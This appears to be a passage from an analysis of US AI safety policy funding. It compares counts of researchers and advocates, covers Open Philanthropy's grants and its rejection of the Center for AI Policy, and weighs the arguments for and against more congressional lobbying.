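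The campaign exposed a gap in what Open Philanthropy had funded. A think tank could publish a reply to the argument about China, and a fellow could explain it inside one office, but neither could go from office to office all year asking members to keep supporting a bill. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists at four companies in 2024: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. CAIP had two. Most of the companies' lobbyists spent much of their time on subjects such as privacy, copyright and electricity, but a company with 65 lobbyists can move some of them to an AI bill within days.

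Lieu, however, wanted evidence of a specific danger, and there was so little of it that more lobbyists would not have been enough to answer him. RAND's experiment on biological attacks, published in 2024, had found that the models of 2023 gave no measurable help. An advocate who met Lieu that April would have had to argue mainly from what future models might do.

### How many researchers and how many advocates?

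In 2025 Green-Lowe tried to count everyone who worked on AI governance in the United States. He used the websites of the organizations he knew and, where necessary, people's LinkedIn profiles. He classified people with titles such as "researcher," "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or outreach as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organizations did.

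He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate, and was confident that the true ratio was between three and four to one. A former colleague at CAIP thought five to one was more realistic but did not publish his own count.

The result depends on which groups we count. Green-Lowe left out CAIP, whose staff were about to lose their jobs, and Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends in the technology. He also left out British institutes, although he thought much of their research was useful in the United States. The table adds each of these groups separately to his original count. The last row shows his own adjustment for researchers who spend part of their time briefing officials.

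| Who is counted | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green-Lowe's original count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 staff, all as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With 64 researchers at three British institutes | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| With credit for researchers' own advocacy | About 180 | About 65 | 2.8 |

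Researchers clearly outnumber advocates in every version. But Green-Lowe decided who worked on AI governance by making what he called a "snap judgment" about each person's biography. He did not publish his list, partly because some organizations prefer not to advertise their concern with catastrophic risk, so others can't easily check his judgments. He also excluded government employees and organizations that mainly recruit people. Horizon and its fellows in Congress and the agencies therefore don't appear on either side, although they were one of the main things Open Philanthropy paid for.

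His former colleague estimated from publicly listed grants that less than 2 percent of AI safety money went to direct lobbying and similar work by 501(c)(4) groups. He had not fully worked out the sums, and he knew that funders leave some political grants off their lists, so he was 90 percent confident only that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5 percent as a best guess. The former colleague put total spending on AI safety at about $800 million a year, which would mean about $20 million for advocacy at that share. But he thought the total could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, so his estimates allow for between $4 million and $300 million for advocacy.

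The total behind this percentage includes technical research on making AI systems safe, which has little to do with Congress, so the percentage doesn't show how funders divide their policy budgets. Open Philanthropy's known grants for AI policy work in Washington give a closer comparison. The grants that can be dated to the end of 2024 or earlier total about $156.7 million. ARI received $3 million of that, or 1.9 percent, and was the only 501(c)(4) among the recipients. CSET's early grants account for much of that imbalance. ARI received 5.6 percent of the money awarded after August 2021.

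Both men had an interest in the answer, since Green-Lowe published his count while asking donors to save CAIP and his colleague was urging readers to fund a successor. Their figures are nonetheless the best available, and the grant records suggest that they were broadly right.

### The case for more lobbying

Green-Lowe thought advocates should outnumber researchers. He compared a researcher to a surveyor who makes every builder on a site slightly faster. The surveyor is worth hiring if there are 1,000 builders, but should help build if there are only two. A study that made every advocate 1 percent more effective would add the equivalent of ten advocates to a force of 1,000, but only about half an advocate to a force of 56.

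The history of Open Philanthropy's grantees shows that research can influence policy without helping advocates, contrary to the assumption behind the comparison. White House officials asked RAND for technical help with the 2023 executive order, and Saif Khan took his research on chips from CSET to the National Security Council. Officials who can act without a vote may need experts more than lobbyists. Green-Lowe's argument is much stronger for Congress, where a good study cannot change the law until enough members support a bill.

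He also had evidence that research was not reaching congressional offices, because people there did not know about two problems that researchers had been writing about for years. In December 2024 he met staff from at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, who were very surprised to learn that whistleblower laws did not cover employees of AI companies. Two months later he met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's reasoning from its internal workings.

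Another complaint was that nobody turned research into bills. Green-Lowe listed 11 policies that researchers had proposed, often several years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to Congress. After CAIP closed, his former colleague knew of no other advocacy group that was still developing a full legal framework for controlling catastrophic risk.

One reader replied that most proposals should be dropped before anyone drafts them. He argued that a few policies probably do most of the good, while others that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. This is a reasonable defense of having more ideas than bills, but only if somebody is choosing between the ideas, and Green-Lowe's complaint was that good proposals were simply going unused.

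The lack of a drafted bill may not have been the main obstacle. Romney and his colleagues turned a two-page framework into a full bill in eight months. Congress employs lawyers who draft bills for members, so Blumenthal and Hawley could probably have had one written if they had made it a priority. An outside group can save an office time by supplying a good draft, but it still has to persuade the office to pursue the bill.

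The shortage of trained advocates is harder to dispute. Green-Lowe's former colleague counted more than ten programs that trained AI safety researchers and none that prepared people to go directly into advocacy. Most advocates had at least ten years' experience, and beginners had few ways to enter the field. Horizon trained people for policy jobs, but it took no policy positions and did not teach them to campaign for a bill. Green-Lowe argued that waiting would not fix the shortage, because people learn to lobby mainly by doing it.

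### The case for caution

A mistake in lobbying can produce a bad law, whereas research mistakes usually waste money. Such a law could last for decades, because Congress has fully repealed fewer than one law per two-year term on average, according to Green-Lowe's former colleague.

Green-Lowe thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh this risk. He estimated that strict rules would cost the AI industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. If the rules had a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life were worth $1 million, the expected benefit would be $1 trillion.

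But this calculation leaves out Muehlhauser's worry that a policy might do harm. If the same rules also had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster of that size, for example by giving the lead to a less careful country, the expected benefit would be zero. Green-Lowe thought such harm was unlikely. He said AI companies' threats to move abroad were a bluff, and that audits would cost too little to drive competitors out of business. He may well have been right about audits, but the argument is much less convincing for broad powers to refuse permits, which gave officials more ways to make mistakes.

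Some people also feared that advocates would make AI safety a partisan cause. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk live in places like Berkeley, California, where 90 percent of voters chose Kamala Harris in 2024, and their examples and vocabulary can put Republicans off. Green-Lowe took this concern seriously but thought that about four hours of training per person would solve most of the problem. He also advised groups to hire from both parties and endorse only bills with sponsors from both.

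A related worry is about timing, which training in tone does not address. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, pointed to California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He argued that if even California rejected a fairly modest bill, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for such laws was weak. Green-Lowe answered that companies would fight a safety bill whenever it appeared, and that people who warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law would look insincere. His reply gives a good reason not to wait forever, but it does little to show that a particular bill is worth proposing even if it fails.

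The last fear was that a weak group would use up the attention that a better one needed. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one bad half-hour meeting could use up the whole year's time. He also said that CAIP met most of the staffers responsible for AI for 30 minutes about once a quarter, or two hours a year. Both claims can be true only if these staffers had far more time for AI than their colleagues, in which case the competition for their attention was less severe. His former colleague thought good meetings could even increase the time Congress gave to AI. After visiting CAIP's demonstrations on Capitol Hill, Representative Bill Foster went to other AI safety events, though he may already have been interested in AI.

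### How the funders replied

Green-Lowe suspected that grantmakers favored research because so many of them had been researchers. He examined the careers of staff at five AI safety funders, gave partial credit for limited political experience, and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political experts. That ratio of 3.8 to one is close to the one he found in the field as a whole. The similarity does not prove that the funders' backgrounds caused the field's ratio, since he chose the categories and weights for both counts himself.

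Before publishing this criticism, he sent it to the five funders. Some corrected factual errors, but he said none gave a satisfactory answer to his main point. One grantmaker objected to his proposal that funders publish numerical targets for advocacy groups, because a group judged by its number of meetings could arrange hundreds of useless ones. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, worried that groups like CAIP would stop speaking honestly about extinction to gain influence. One person who made recommendations for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted relying mainly on the opinions of others in Washington.

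Open Philanthropy gave the clearest reasons in its 2025 email rejecting CAIP. It praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes," and thought its lobbying record was better than expected but not strong enough. It also set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, saying that political sensitivities and the lack of a tax deduction made money for them scarce. An ordinary charity could do much of what CAIP did well, such as developing detailed policies.

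That last reason makes sense for a funder with little money for lobbying, because it should spend that money on work that only a lobbying group can do. But it put CAIP in a difficult position, because donors could treat its bill-writing as work for a charity, while the charities that Open Philanthropy funded mostly stayed away from writing bills. The email also gave no figures, so Green-Lowe could not tell how much better CAIP's lobbying needed to be.

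Funders have since looked for people with more political experience. Open Philanthropy advertised for an experienced policy professional to lead its "US AI policy engagement and advocacy work" and direct $10 million to $30 million in funding. The team had nine people and planned to give away more than $150 million a year. In late 2024 the team had said that it spent almost no time advocating particular policies itself, but the new adviser was to build coalitions and help colleagues advance policy goals. After Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, it advertised for one or two more advisers from a range of political backgrounds. The team had grown to 11 by then.

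In its job notice *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, Longview, which also advises donors, listed work in congressional offices, campaigns and advocacy groups among the experience it wanted. It accepted think tank experience instead, so it could still have hired another researcher.
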